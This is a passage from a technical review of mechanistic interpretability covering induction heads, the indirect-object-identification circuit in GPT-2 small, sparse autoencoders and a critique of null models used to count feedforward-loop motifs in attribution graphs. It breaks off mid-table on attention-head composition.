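# Recurring structures across the layers of trained neural networks: how they are found, followed through depth and checked for anomalies

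## What counts as a recurring structure in a neural network

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Nobody designs the resulting computation, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work it out afterwards from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network produces on a given input. They keep finding the same structures. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described an early case in the image classifier InceptionV1. Its units for curved edges come in families. The members of a family detect the same curve at different orientations and together cover all 360 degrees, so understanding one member helps researchers understand the rest.

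Language models have far too many parts for anyone to study one at a time, so repetition would be even more useful in them. How much effort it saves depends on whether parts that look the same also perform the same function.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the vector at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this process in a form that circuit researchers still commonly use. It centers on the residual stream, the running vector for each token. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. At any depth, the stream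 is just the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added, so layer 20 can still use information from layer 2 unless a layer in between cancels it.

Two kinds of component do the reading and adding. MLP blocks process each token's vector separately, while attention heads move information between positions, a division of labour that Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, take as their starting point. For a single head, the output at token *i* is

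$$h(x)_i = W_O W_V \sum_j A_{ij}\, x_j$$

where $x_j$ is the residual-stream vector at token *j* and $A_{ij}$ is the share of its attention that token *i* gives to token *j*. The table of all these shares is the head's attention pattern. To compute it, the head derives a "query" vector from each token and a "key" vector from each token, and attention is high where a query matches a key. Queries and keys have their own weight matrices, separate from $W_O$ and $W_V$, so where a head looks is independent of what it moves. Two heads can have identical attention patterns and add quite different things to the stream.

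GPT-2 small, released in 2019, is one of the models that interpretability researchers have studied most closely. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Researchers name a head by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### Features, circuits and ablation

Attention heads and MLP blocks are coarse units, and even a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues proposed features as a better unit. A feature is a direction in activation space, usually a combination of many neurons. The standard explanation for why neurons respond to unrelated things is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap.

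A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that tries to undo the overlap. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues set out the usual form in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). An encoder turns an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ into a long list of coefficients $z_j$, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder rebuilds the vector as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}$$

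with one learned direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ per feature and a constant vector $\mathbf{b}$. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the size of the coefficients, and the penalty pushes most of them to zero.

An SAE describes what is present at one point in the network, but not how an MLP block turns its input into its output. To describe that computation, *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) explored the transcoder, a wider layer that learns to imitate the block with few units active at once. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

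After naming the parts, researchers look for circuits, subsets of components and connections that cause a particular behaviour. One way to propose a circuit is to build an attribution graph for a single prompt. Its nodes are the features active on that prompt, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and "error nodes" for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. The edge from feature *s* to feature *t* has the weight $a_s w_{s\to t}$, the activation of *s* times the strength of the direct connection. To make these effects add up exactly, Ameisen and colleagues hold every attention pattern fixed at its value for the prompt, so the graph shows what attention heads carry between tokens but not why they attended where they did. When their largest cross-layer transcoder for an 18-layer model replaced the MLP blocks, the top prediction matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts.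 Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and colleagues also note that a graph, because it covers one prompt, can show how a model computes 57 + 39 without showing how it adds in general.

Researchers use ablation to test hypotheses suggested by graphs and patterns. They remove a component's output and measure how the behaviour changes. They can do this by setting the output to zero, but later components may rely on its usual level, so zero is an unusual input for them. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results with zeros and instead replaced each output with its average over comparable sentences. The average keeps information common to those sentences, such as the fact that a head is passing on a name, but loses details that vary between them, such as which name it is.

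### Induction heads

If token A was followed by B earlier in a text, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next when A appears again. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability of "sat".

Elhage and colleagues explained how induction heads work in transformers with two layers and no MLP blocks. A previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token into the next position, so if B follows A, the position of B also contains information about A. The induction head in the second layer builds its keys from this information. When A appears again, its query matches the key at B's position, so the head attends there and copies B towards the output. A one-layer model cannot do this, because the second head needs the first head's output. The mechanism also works on sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of English doesn't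 help.

In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads in larger models purely by behaviour, because reading the mechanism off the weights becomes much harder once a model has MLP blocks. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend back to the token that followed the current one last time (prefix matching) and raise that token's logit (copying). The choice was reasonable, but it means that a head in a large model gets the label for what it does on an artificial test, however it is built. Olsson and colleagues argued that such heads might account for most of a model's in-context learning, its ability to predict better as it sees more of a text. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models and as correlational for the largest.

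*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later provided causal evidence from somewhat larger models by zeroing all their induction heads. This reduced models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic prediction task and made a 3-billion-parameter model perform much worse. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

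### Indirect object identification

The other standard example is a grammar task, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should answer "Mary". Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does it and arrived at a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. Three of the classes carry the main argument:

- Duplicate-token heads act at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has occurred before, and where.
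- S-inhibition heads (S for subject) act at the end of the sentence. They attend to the second "John" and pass the signal on to the queries of the name-mover heads, which then attend less to "John".
- Name-mover heads, also at the end, attend to the name that remains and copy it to the output.

To find these heads, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They replaced one head's contribution along one path with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how far the logit of "Mary" fell relative to that of "John". They then tested what each head does. For the name-movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0), they fed in the internal vector for a name and checked whether the head's output put that name in the top five predictions. It did more than 95% of the time, against less than 20% for an average head. When they ablated every attention head outside the 26 in the circuit,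 87% of the full model's logit difference remained.

Published results disagree on how well GPT-2 small performs the IOI task. Wang and colleagues found that it preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, found that the model ranked the right name first in only 13% of cases and above the wrong name in 57%, and concluded that it does not solve the task. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since the model can rank the right name above the wrong one but below some other word. But the 57% and the 99.3% are measures of the same preference. Xu used one sentence template, while Wang and colleagues used fifteen. The size of the gap is a good reason to specify the prompts behind any claim about "the IOI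 circuit".

### Four kinds of repetition

Researchers use "repetition", "recurrence" and "motif" for findings that have little to do with one another.

Sometimes the recurring structure is a wiring pattern, which is the same arrangement of connections regardless of which parts it connects. One example is a previous-token head that feeds an induction head. In an attribution graph, another would be a feature that influences a second feature both directly and through a third. Network scientists use "motif" only for a small subgraph that occurs more often than it would in a randomised network with similar overall properties. An anomaly in wiring is an arrangement much rarer than expected by chance, or a part whose connections fit none of the common arrangements.

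A type of component can also recur. GPT-2 small has S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 and name-movers in layers 9 and 10, and heads of the same type need not connect to each other. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 are anomalous because they attend to names as name-movers do but lower the logit of the attended name. Wang and colleagues call them negative name-movers and speculate that they help the model hedge its predictions.

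A feature can also recur by persisting through depth. Layers only add to the residual stream, so a direction that one layer writes will still be there many layers later if nothing cancels it. SAEs trained separately on each layer should therefore find it repeatedly, even though later layers may not compute it again. A feature that suddenly vanishes or changes direction at some layer would count as an anomaly, as would a value in the stream far larger than all the others.

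A stronger claim is that the network repeats a computation, meaning that several layers, usually neighbours, apply the same operation to the stream one after another, roughly as a program runs a loop. The contents of the stream may change at every step while the operation stays the same, which is the reverse of a persisting feature. The pattern breaks when a layer does something its neighbours do not, or when an input takes a different path through the layers than ordinary inputs do.

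### Why chance matters

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "significant" activity using a then-standard analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. In a small demonstration, a language model with entirely random weights is given 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of its internal directions correlate significantly, by the usual threshold, with whether a review is positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove this error, but other errors would remain.

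Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models and on randomised copies of the same models. In many settings, features from the randomised copies scored about as well for interpretability as those from the originals. Korznikov and colleagues instead trained an SAE whose directions were held close to their random starting values, and it scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for a fully trained one. So if an interpretable feature turns up in several layers, its interpretability alone is weak evidence that the network learned it.

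A null model estimates how often a structure would appear, or how large an effect would be, if nothing special were going on. The right null model depends on the claim. For claims about wiring, it is a graph with shuffled connections. To judge how strongly one head feeds another, Elhage and colleagues subtracted the value they would expect from random matrices of the same shape. For claims about features, it is a network with random weights, a network with only some blocks reset, or an early checkpoint from training. For ablations, the usual control is to remove an equal number of random heads from the same layers, and it can considerably change the conclusion. Xu removed five heads from OLMo 1B that had the attention pattern expected of heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week. All five were in layer 0. Removing them lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points, but removing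 five random heads from that layer lowered it by 57.5 points on average.

### Looking alike, being connected alike, having the same effect

Even a structure that recurs more often than chance would predict can be "the same" in different respects. Two heads look alike if they have similar attention patterns, and two features look alike if they respond to similar text or point in similar directions. Two components are connected alike if they read from and write to the same kinds of parts, and they have the same causal effect if removing or altering either one changes the output in the same way. The IOI circuit shows that components can match in one of these respects without matching in another.

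The negative name-movers look like name-movers but have the opposite effect. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads differ in both their attention patterns and their inputs, but both supply the S-inhibition heads with the position of the first "John". At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John", whereas induction heads attend to the word after it and depend on previous-token heads to find it. When Wang and colleagues altered only the position signal in the two groups' outputs, the logit difference dropped by at least 88% as much as when they altered it in the S-inhibition heads themselves. The induction heads' role here is not part of their definition, because they supply the position of an earlier name rather than a prediction of the next word.

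Xu's results suggest that a head's attention pattern can be a poor guide to its causal role. In Pythia 1B, which solves the task well, several late heads attend to the correct name just as name-movers should. Removing the top five raised accuracy by 7 points, close to the effect of removing random heads (a rise of 2.7 points, with a standard deviation of 4.0). Removing the previous-token heads lowered it by 82 points. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) similarly finds that, on other tasks, the heads that represent a concept in the same way across question formats are almost entirely different from those with a measurable causal effect, although both groups sit at similar depths.

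Causal tests can also miss a component's role. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name-movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. Four of the eight strongest backup heads had closely resembled name-movers before the ablation, while the others had behaved in various other ways. A small effect after ablation can therefore mean either that a component does nothing or that other components compensate for its loss.

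A large ablation effect is also ambiguous, because the ablated components may serve many tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two methods to extract circuits of heads and MLP blocks for six tasks in five models. With one method, ablating a task's own circuit reduced performance on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating other tasks' circuits. With the other method, the difference was 5.4 points. The circuits shared many components, even between tasks as different as addition and science questions. Li and Subramani acknowledge that these shared components may be reusable and worth studying in their own right, but a component that every task needs is poor evidence that any two tasks use the same algorithm.

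## Wiring patterns counted against chance

Interpretability researchers first used the word "motif" for arrangements they kept noticing as they read through the weights of vision networks. That work gave good evidence of what the repeated parts do but did not compare the networks with random graphs. More recent studies count motifs in language models and do make that comparison, but the comparison has a serious fault, and the studies give little evidence of what the motifs do.

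### Symmetric wiring in InceptionV1

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) counted ten rotated copies of the curve detector in InceptionV1 and examined the weights connecting them to simpler curve detectors in the previous layer. Each later detector receives positive weights from earlier detectors with the same orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation.

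InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so the connection between two units is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. For a matching pair, the positive weights lie along the curve, so the later unit adds up evidence for a short piece of curve at each point along it. For the next copy in the family, the pattern of weights rotates by the same angle as the curve.

The name for this property is equivariance. Rotating the image has the same effect on the family as reassigning each unit's activation to its neighbour:

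$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $f(x)$ lists the ten activations, and $g$ rotates the image on the left-hand side and reorders the units on the right. Convolutional networks are designed to apply the same weights at every position in the image, which automatically creates copies at different positions. The rotated copies were not designed and emerged during training.

Similar wiring connects quite different features. Some units detect a boundary between two colours at a particular angle, and units in the next layer combine them to detect a patch of one colour surrounded by the other, whatever the angle. The weights between these layers follow the same pattern as those that build another oriented family, the high-low frequency detectors, but with inputs and outputs exchanged. Small curves combine into small circles early in the network, and large curves combine into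 large circles in the same way later. Olah and colleagues described another motif, "unioning over cases", in *Zoom In*. InceptionV1 processes left-facing and right-facing dog heads along two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other, then combines the pathways in units that respond to either direction.

None of this work compared pattern counts with those in random networks. The published diagrams show curve detectors hand-picked for clean weights, and some families are missing transformed copies. But there is good evidence that the copies perform the same function. When researchers rotate an image that activates one curve detector, that unit gradually stops responding and the next one starts. Olah and colleagues also set a curve detector's weights by hand, following the scheme they had found in the network, and the result behaved much like the original.

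### The triad census

IEEE's *Network motifs* traces the statistical method to a 2002 paper by Milo and colleagues, who applied it to gene regulation, neuronal wiring, food webs, electronic circuits and the World Wide Web. The method begins with a census of every set of three nodes in a directed graph. Ignoring node labels, three nodes can have 16 patterns of links. In 13 of these all three nodes are connected, and in the other three at least one node has no link. The documentation of igraph, a software library for analysing graphs, credits this triad census to Holland and Leinhardt, who worked on social networks.

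The feedforward loop, in which A influences C both directly and through B, has attracted the most attention. The name is slightly misleading because the influence never returns to A. A chain has the same links except the direct one from A to C, and a cycle is a chain in which C also influences A.

The next step is to build random graphs for comparison. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter from a course on biological circuits, describes cutting every edge in half and joining each front half to a randomly chosen back half. Every node keeps its degrees, the numbers of its incoming and outgoing edges. Without this constraint, a graph with a few highly connected nodes would differ from the random ones for that reason alone. Winkler and Reichardt (2014), in *Node-Specific Triad Pattern Mining for Complex-Network Analysis*, describe a version that repeatedly picks two edges and swaps their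 endpoints, undoing any swap that would duplicate an existing edge. It also preserves the number of two-way links, where A influences B and B influences A.

The Z-score for pattern $i$ is the difference between the real count and the random average, in units of the standard deviation across the random graphs:

$$Z_i = \frac{N_i - \langle N_i^{\text{rand}} \rangle}{\sigma_i^{\text{rand}}}$$

A graph with 120 feedforward loops has a Z-score of 5 if random graphs average 70 with a standard deviation of 10. In the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*, Milo and colleagues found 42 loops, compared with the 7 ± 5 expected by chance, so Z = 7.

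Larger networks tend to have larger Z-scores. To compare networks of different sizes, researchers divide the list of Z-scores by its overall length:

$$SP_i = \frac{Z_i}{\sqrt{\sum_j Z_j^2}}$$

The result is the significance profile. Two networks with Z-scores of (3, −4) and (30, −40) on two patterns both have the profile (0.6, −0.8). The cosine similarity between two profiles measures how alike they are. Milo, Alon and colleagues later used profiles to sort unrelated networks into a few "superfamilies". *All in the network family* reports that microbial gene networks fell into one superfamily, and networks for development and neuronal wiring fell into another.

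A high Z-score reveals little about what a pattern does, because identical wiring can do different jobs, even in biology, where the method was invented. Each of the three edges in a feedforward loop can activate or repress its target, which gives eight versions, and the loop's final target may need both inputs or only one. *Analysis of feedforward loops* describes the effects in cells. If all three edges activate and the final target needs both inputs, it switches on after a delay, so brief signals don't activate it. If either input is enough, it switches off after a delay instead. If the intermediate gene represses the final target, the loop can produce a short pulse.

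### Motifs in small trained networks

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, applied the method to artificial networks. They trained small classifiers, including one with 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and 4 outputs. Every unit in such a network connects to every unit in the next layer, so every possible pattern is present at first. Zambra and colleagues therefore fitted a bell curve to the weights, discarded the majority of connections, whose weights lay near its centre, and counted patterns of four and five units among the strong connections that remained.

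A feedforward loop, in which A feeds B and both feed C, could not occur in these networks because the edge from A to C would have to skip B's layer, and they have no connections that skip layers. The common patterns included the diamond, in which one unit feeds two others and both feed a fourth. Transformers allow direct influence across many layers through the residual stream, so the architecture determines whether feedforward loops are possible, even before training.

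Zambra and colleagues trained networks on two artificial datasets, one hierarchical and one made of separate clusters, using three standard schemes for setting the random starting weights. All the networks learned to classify their training data perfectly. Their four-unit profiles were similar across datasets and schemes, and a larger network trained on handwritten digits had a similar profile. But with two of the schemes, much of the profile was already there before training. The third scheme, which drew all weights from one narrow normal distribution, gave a flatter initial profile that changed more during training.

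This makes it hard to attribute the motifs to learning. Zambra and colleagues acknowledge that some motifs might come from the layered design alone and not be critical to processing information. The five-unit patterns differed more between datasets, but the researchers could not tell whether the cause was the data, the starting weights or noise from training.

### Feedforward loops in 99 attribution graphs

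In 2026 Michael J. Kenney applied the triad census to attribution graphs, which show how features influence one another on a single prompt. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) lists Kenney's tool, circuit-motifs, among the community projects for the interpretability platform Neuronpedia and links to its code. The results are in a post on the forum LessWrong, whose automatic filter rejected it under a rule against work that relies on a language model. That rule concerns how a post was written, so the rejection does not show that the counts are wrong. But Kenney is the only author, and there appears to be no paper or independent count to check the figures against.

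The 99 graphs came from Neuronpedia and had 24 to 433 nodes and 82 to 31,265 edges. Kenney sorted them into nine categories, including arithmetic, code, factual recall and safety, and compared each graph with 1,000 random versions.

| Pattern | Possible if all edges point to later layers? | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | Yes | Above chance in all 99 graphs; mean Z +25.7, maximum +63.5 |
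| Chain | Yes | Above chance in 97% of graphs; mean Z +19.8 |
| Cycle | No | Below chance in 98% of graphs; none found in any graph |
| Five patterns with one two-way edge | No | Below chance in 99–100% of graphs; mean Z about −15 to −17 |
| Three other patterns with two-way edges | No | Below chance in 64–94% of graphs |

The post wrongly describes the chain as A sending to both B and C, which is a fan-out. The census label it uses, 021C, refers to A → B → C.

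The average profiles for the nine categories were very similar, with cosine similarities from 0.90 to 0.998. Kenney shuffled the category labels 10,000 times and found no pair of categories more alike than expected by chance. Graphs grouped at random resembled the overall average more closely than the real categories did. Tasks differed in the strength of individual patterns, with the distribution of Z-scores varying significantly between categories for 11 of the 16 patterns. Creative prompts had the weakest excess of loops, though Kenney cautions that the labels were coarse and some categories small.

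Several checks tested how much the profile depends on the setup. Running one prompt through Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B gave profiles with similarities of 0.86 to 0.91. Changing the cut-off for weak edges in a single graph gave similarities of 0.84 to 0.99. Kenney also compared graphs of 21 prompts traced with both cross-layer and single-layer transcoders. The average similarity was 0.981, but loops were the most prominent pattern in all 21 single-layer graphs, while chains were the most prominent in 13 of the 21 cross-layer graphs.

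More troubling, the strength of the loop pattern on a prompt under one kind of transcoder was essentially uncorrelated with its strength on the same prompt under the other. If the measure captured something about how the model handles each prompt, the two kinds should at least roughly agree on which prompts show the pattern more strongly. Kenney attributes the result to a systematic effect of the transcoder. That could explain why one kind gives higher values overall, but not why the two kinds rank the prompts so differently.

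### Loops in the Dallas prompt

Kenney then traced individual loops for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model should complete with "Austin". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had used this prompt as an introductory example in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, their study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. They noticed that one feature often influences another along several paths of different lengths, and compared this to the "coherent" feedforward loop in biology, where the direct and indirect paths affect the target in the same direction. They observed this in individual circuits and did not count loops.

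Kenney ranked the loops in the graph by the weight of their edges and described six, in three stages:

- In layers 1 and 2, three loops process the words "state", "capital of" and "Dallas". In each, the word's token vector feeds a feature in layer 1 and another in layer 2, and the layer 1 feature also feeds the layer 2 one. The loop for "state" is the strongest in the whole graph, with a weight of 46.3.
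- In layers 10 to 16, a feature for Austin and Texas feeds two features that promote the answer "Austin", in layers 15 and 16. This loop has a weight of 6.8.
- In layers 14 to 16, two loops involve a feature that promotes naming a capital. One passes the general idea of a capital forward, but its direct edge from layer 14 to layer 16 is negative, so it partly suppresses the generic answer. The other supports "Austin", and all its edges are positive.

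Kenney interprets the stages as grounding the words, working out the answer and choosing between competing outputs. This is a plausible account of the prompt and fits the feature labels, but the loops support it less than the post suggests. Every layer can read the original token vector from the residual stream, so a word that activates one feature in layer 1 and a related one in layer 2 will easily produce a loop. The loop that supposedly resolves the question starts from a feature that already concerns Austin and Texas, so the step from Dallas to Texas must happen earlier, and none of the six loops covers that step.

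The six come from the top twelve, judging by their numbering, and Kenney does not describe the others. Kenney also did no ablation. One could test whether the loop matters by removing the direct edge or the indirect route and checking whether the answer changes more than it does after removing other edges of similar weight.

Kenney also suggests an analogy with loops that filter out brief signals in cells, but leaves open whether loops in transformers do anything similar. The loops in cells work because the signal along the indirect route takes time to build up. A transformer makes a single pass through its layers for each token, with no comparable delay. A feature might still need input along both routes to become active, but that would depend on its threshold and the sizes of the inputs, which a triad census does not measure.

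The post applies the same analysis to the model's refusal of a question about making a bomb. That graph has 69 nodes and 876 edges. Its loops have a Z-score of +19.0, but its chains have only +7.9, compared with +19.4 for chains in the Dallas graph. Kenney infers that the refusal depends more on parallel streams of evidence that converge late, and the Dallas answer more on a sequence of steps. One graph of each type is weak evidence for this. The fan-in pattern, in which two unconnected nodes feed a third, was also less common in the refusal graph than expected by chance, although convergence might be expected to make it more common.

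### What the random graphs must have contained

According to Kenney, the random graphs preserved every node's degrees and kept all edges pointing from earlier layers to later ones. The results in the table contradict this. If all edges point downstream, no graph, real or random, can contain a cycle or a two-way edge. For a pattern with either, the real count, the random average and the standard deviation would all be zero, which makes the Z-score 0/0. A Z-score of −15 for a pattern that never occurs in the real graph means that the random graphs contain it, with an average count 15 times the standard deviation. At least some of the random graphs therefore broke the layer order. The two-way edges in the random graphs also rule out the procedure that Winkler and Reichardt describe, because it would have added none.

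If the randomization did not preserve layer order, that order alone explains part of the excess of feedforward loops. When three nodes are all linked by one-way edges, the edges can be oriented in 8 ways. Two of these are cycles and the other 6 are feedforward loops. If every edge must point downstream, cycles are impossible, so every such triangle is a feedforward loop.

In the earlier example, suppose the random graphs average 70 loops because they contain about 93 triangles, three quarters of which are loops. Restoring the layer order would make all 93 triangles loops. A real graph with 120 loops would then have a Z-score of about 2.7 instead of 5, assuming the same standard deviation.

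Two-way edges increase the bias. Each uses two edges to link one pair of nodes, which leaves fewer edges to complete triangles elsewhere, and a triangle that contains one counts as a different pattern. The refusal graph has 876 edges out of 2,346 possible downstream links. Placing that many edges at random among the downstream links would give about 2,730 feedforward loops on average, while placing them without regard to direction would give about 1,100. By this calculation, which ignores degrees, a graph with no structure apart from its order would have two and a half times as many loops as the random graphs used to judge it. Preserving degrees would narrow the gap by restoring some of the order, because nodes in early layers have mostly outgoing edges and nodes in late layers mostly incoming ones.

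Impossible patterns also distort the comparison between tasks. Ten of the 16 patterns contain a cycle or a two-way edge, so they cannot occur in any attribution graph. Graphs of every task will tend to score below chance on these ten, which accounts for some of the similarity between their profiles. Kenney found differences between tasks in 11 patterns, but only six can occur, so at least five of the 11 have a real count of zero in every graph. The Z-scores for these patterns depend entirely on the random graphs, and therefore on the number of nodes and edges and how the edges are distributed. Across all the graphs, the raw Z-score for loops had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the number of edges.

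Attribution graphs may still contain more loops than a correct null model would predict. Lindsey and colleagues saw converging paths in circuits they examined by hand. But we can't infer from the mean Z-score of +25.7 whether there is an excess or how large it is.

### When the null model allows only one graph

The obvious remedy is to enforce the layer order. *A Path Already Walked* (2026), an anonymous workshop paper that proposes tests without running any, recommends that null models for transformer graphs preserve the architecture, edge density, node degrees and layer order. This is sensible, but each added constraint reduces the number of random graphs that satisfy all of them, sometimes to one.

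A graph with four nodes, numbered by depth, and the edges 1→2, 1→3, 2→3, 2→4 and 3→4 contains two feedforward loops, one among nodes 1, 2 and 3 and the other among nodes 2, 3 and 4. No other arrangement of the edges preserves the degrees and the order. Node 2 has one incoming edge, which can only come from node 1. Node 3 has two, which must come from nodes 1 and 2. Node 1 has then used both its outgoing edges, so the two edges into node 4 must come from nodes 2 and 3. Every randomized version is therefore the original graph, with exactly two loops, so the standard deviation is zero and the Z-score is undefined.

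If we preserve the degrees but drop the layer order, one other arrangement becomes possible: 1→3, 1→4, 2→3, 2→4 and 3→2. It has no feedforward loops, and it has a two-way edge between nodes 2 and 3. Across the two arrangements, the mean number of loops is 1 and the standard deviation is 1, so the original graph scores Z = +1 for loops. It scores −1 for each of the two patterns that contain the two-way edge. This small example shows the same result as Kenney's, with loops above chance and two-way patterns below it, in a graph that its degrees and layer order determine completely.

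Real attribution graphs are much larger and will usually allow many arrangements, but parts of them may still be almost fixed. The standard deviation can then be so small that a difference of a few loops produces a large Z-score. *People, Places & Things* (2026), a study of networks of research projects, publications and patents, faced a related problem because every output in its data belonged to a project by construction. A motif that included this fixed hierarchy would survive any shuffling, so the study left the project out of most of its motif definitions.

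For attribution graphs, a reasonable compromise might be to swap edges only if they connect the same two layers. *A Path Already Walked* suggests something similar for graphs of attention heads, to preserve the density of connections between each pair of layers. The analysis should also report how many distinct graphs the shuffling produced, so that readers can tell whether the comparison involved any real randomness.

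### Other objections to motif counts

Network scientists criticised these null models long before anyone applied them to language models. Winkler and Reichardt point out that the usual shuffling destroys any larger grouping of nodes. If a network consists of several tightly connected communities, those communities alone will make some patterns unusually common. Features in an attribution graph that respond to the same word or concept may well form such communities.

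The counts also depend on one another. Adding an edge from A to C turns a chain from A to B to C into a feedforward loop, so one count falls as the other rises. In the gene networks that Milo and colleagues studied, the three patterns that were rarer than chance are all parts of the loop, so their rarity and the loop's abundance are largely the same finding. Winkler (*On the Role of Triadic Substructures in Complex Networks*, 2015) found unavoidable correlations between the counts of certain patterns even in artificial networks, and advised accounting for them before assigning a function to any motif. *Auditing bipartite motif interpretations* (2026) found this problem in a small network of tourists' ratings. Two components of a motif count rose and fell almost together across the random graphs. The real network clearly differed from chance, but the data could not show which component was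 responsible, so the paper did not attribute the difference to either.

A single dense cluster can also produce a huge count. Chen, Matejek and colleagues call this a combinatorial artifact in *Algorithmic tools for understanding the motif structure of networks* (2024). In their example, choosing 3 of 12 outer nodes and 4 of 9 nodes in a fully connected group gives 220 × 126 = 27,720 copies of one motif, all from the same small region. Similarly, ten features that each link to every feature downstream contain 120 feedforward loops, which should not be counted as 120 separate discoveries. The risk is greater in attribution graphs than in the networks for which biologists designed the method. The refusal graph contains 37% of its possible downstream links, while the version of the *E. coli* network that Winkler and Reichardt used, with 423 nodes and 519 edges, links fewer than 1% of its pairs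 of nodes.

Winkler and Reichardt's own solution is to compute separate Z-scores for each node, using only the triads that include it. They found that motifs were often very unevenly distributed, so a pattern that was above chance across a whole network could be below chance around particular nodes. The Dallas graph may have such a concentration, since its feature for naming a capital is the target of five different loops.

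*Compression-based inference of network motif sets* (2023) instead counts a set of motifs as significant if it allows a shorter description of the whole network. This method accounts for overlaps and correlations between patterns and does not require choosing a null model in advance. It would be a useful second check on attribution graphs, although it too would only establish that a pattern recurs.

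Evidence from network science is mixed on whether recurring wiring patterns serve the same function. Winkler simulated coupled oscillators and found that certain three-node motifs clearly affected the oscillators' behaviour even inside a larger network, so wiring can constrain what a system does. But Winkler considered it unsettled whether similar structure implies similar function in general. In language models, nobody seems to have tested whether removing corresponding edges in two feedforward loops from different prompts has corresponding effects.

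### Flagging graphs with unusual profiles

Kenney proposes using the typical profile as a baseline for detecting anomalies. A graph with unusually few loops, or with patterns that are rare in other graphs, might indicate an unusual computation worth examining. Kenney has not tested the idea systematically.

A deviation would currently be hard to interpret, because the profile changes with the cut-off for weak edges and the type of transcoder, and the comparison graphs appear to be wrong. Creative prompts would be among the first flagged, since they have the weakest excess of loops, but there is no reason to think anything is wrong with them. A profile for the whole graph could also miss a single odd component whose effect disappears in the average. Scores for individual nodes would work better, because they would at least help locate the problem.

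A fair test would need graphs from prompts on which the model is known to do something abnormal, and graphs of matching size from ordinary prompts of matching length. The motif profile would have to separate the two groups better than node and edge counts do. *A Path Already Walked* sets a comparable standard for a related proposal, to group fine-tuned models by their motif profiles. It counts the proposal as a failure if the profiles "collapse under calibrated nulls".

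## Links between attention heads read from their weights

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, so researchers have to trace many prompts before they can say that a link recurs. A model's weights, however, are the same for every prompt. If one attention head writes to the directions that a later head reads, that link exists whatever the input. Researchers can find it without running the model, but finding it doesn't show that the model ever uses it.

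### Where a head looks and what it writes

Elhage and colleagues combined each head's four weight matrices into two. The QK matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$, decides where the head looks. The score

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$$

measures how well the query of token *i* matches the key of token *j*, and the softmax function turns a token's scores into shares of attention that add up to one. The OV matrix, $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$, is the product in the earlier formula for a head's output and decides what the head writes.

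The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so both matrices are 768 by 768. But each head works in only 64 dimensions, so each matrix has rank at most 64.

A later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways, and each corresponds to a product of two matrices:

| Type | Product | What the earlier head changes | Example in GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query composition | $W_{QK}^{\text{later}\,\top}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ | What the later head looks for | S-inhibition head 7.9 to name-mover 9.9 |
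| Key composition | $W_{QK}^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ | Which tokens match | Previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5 |
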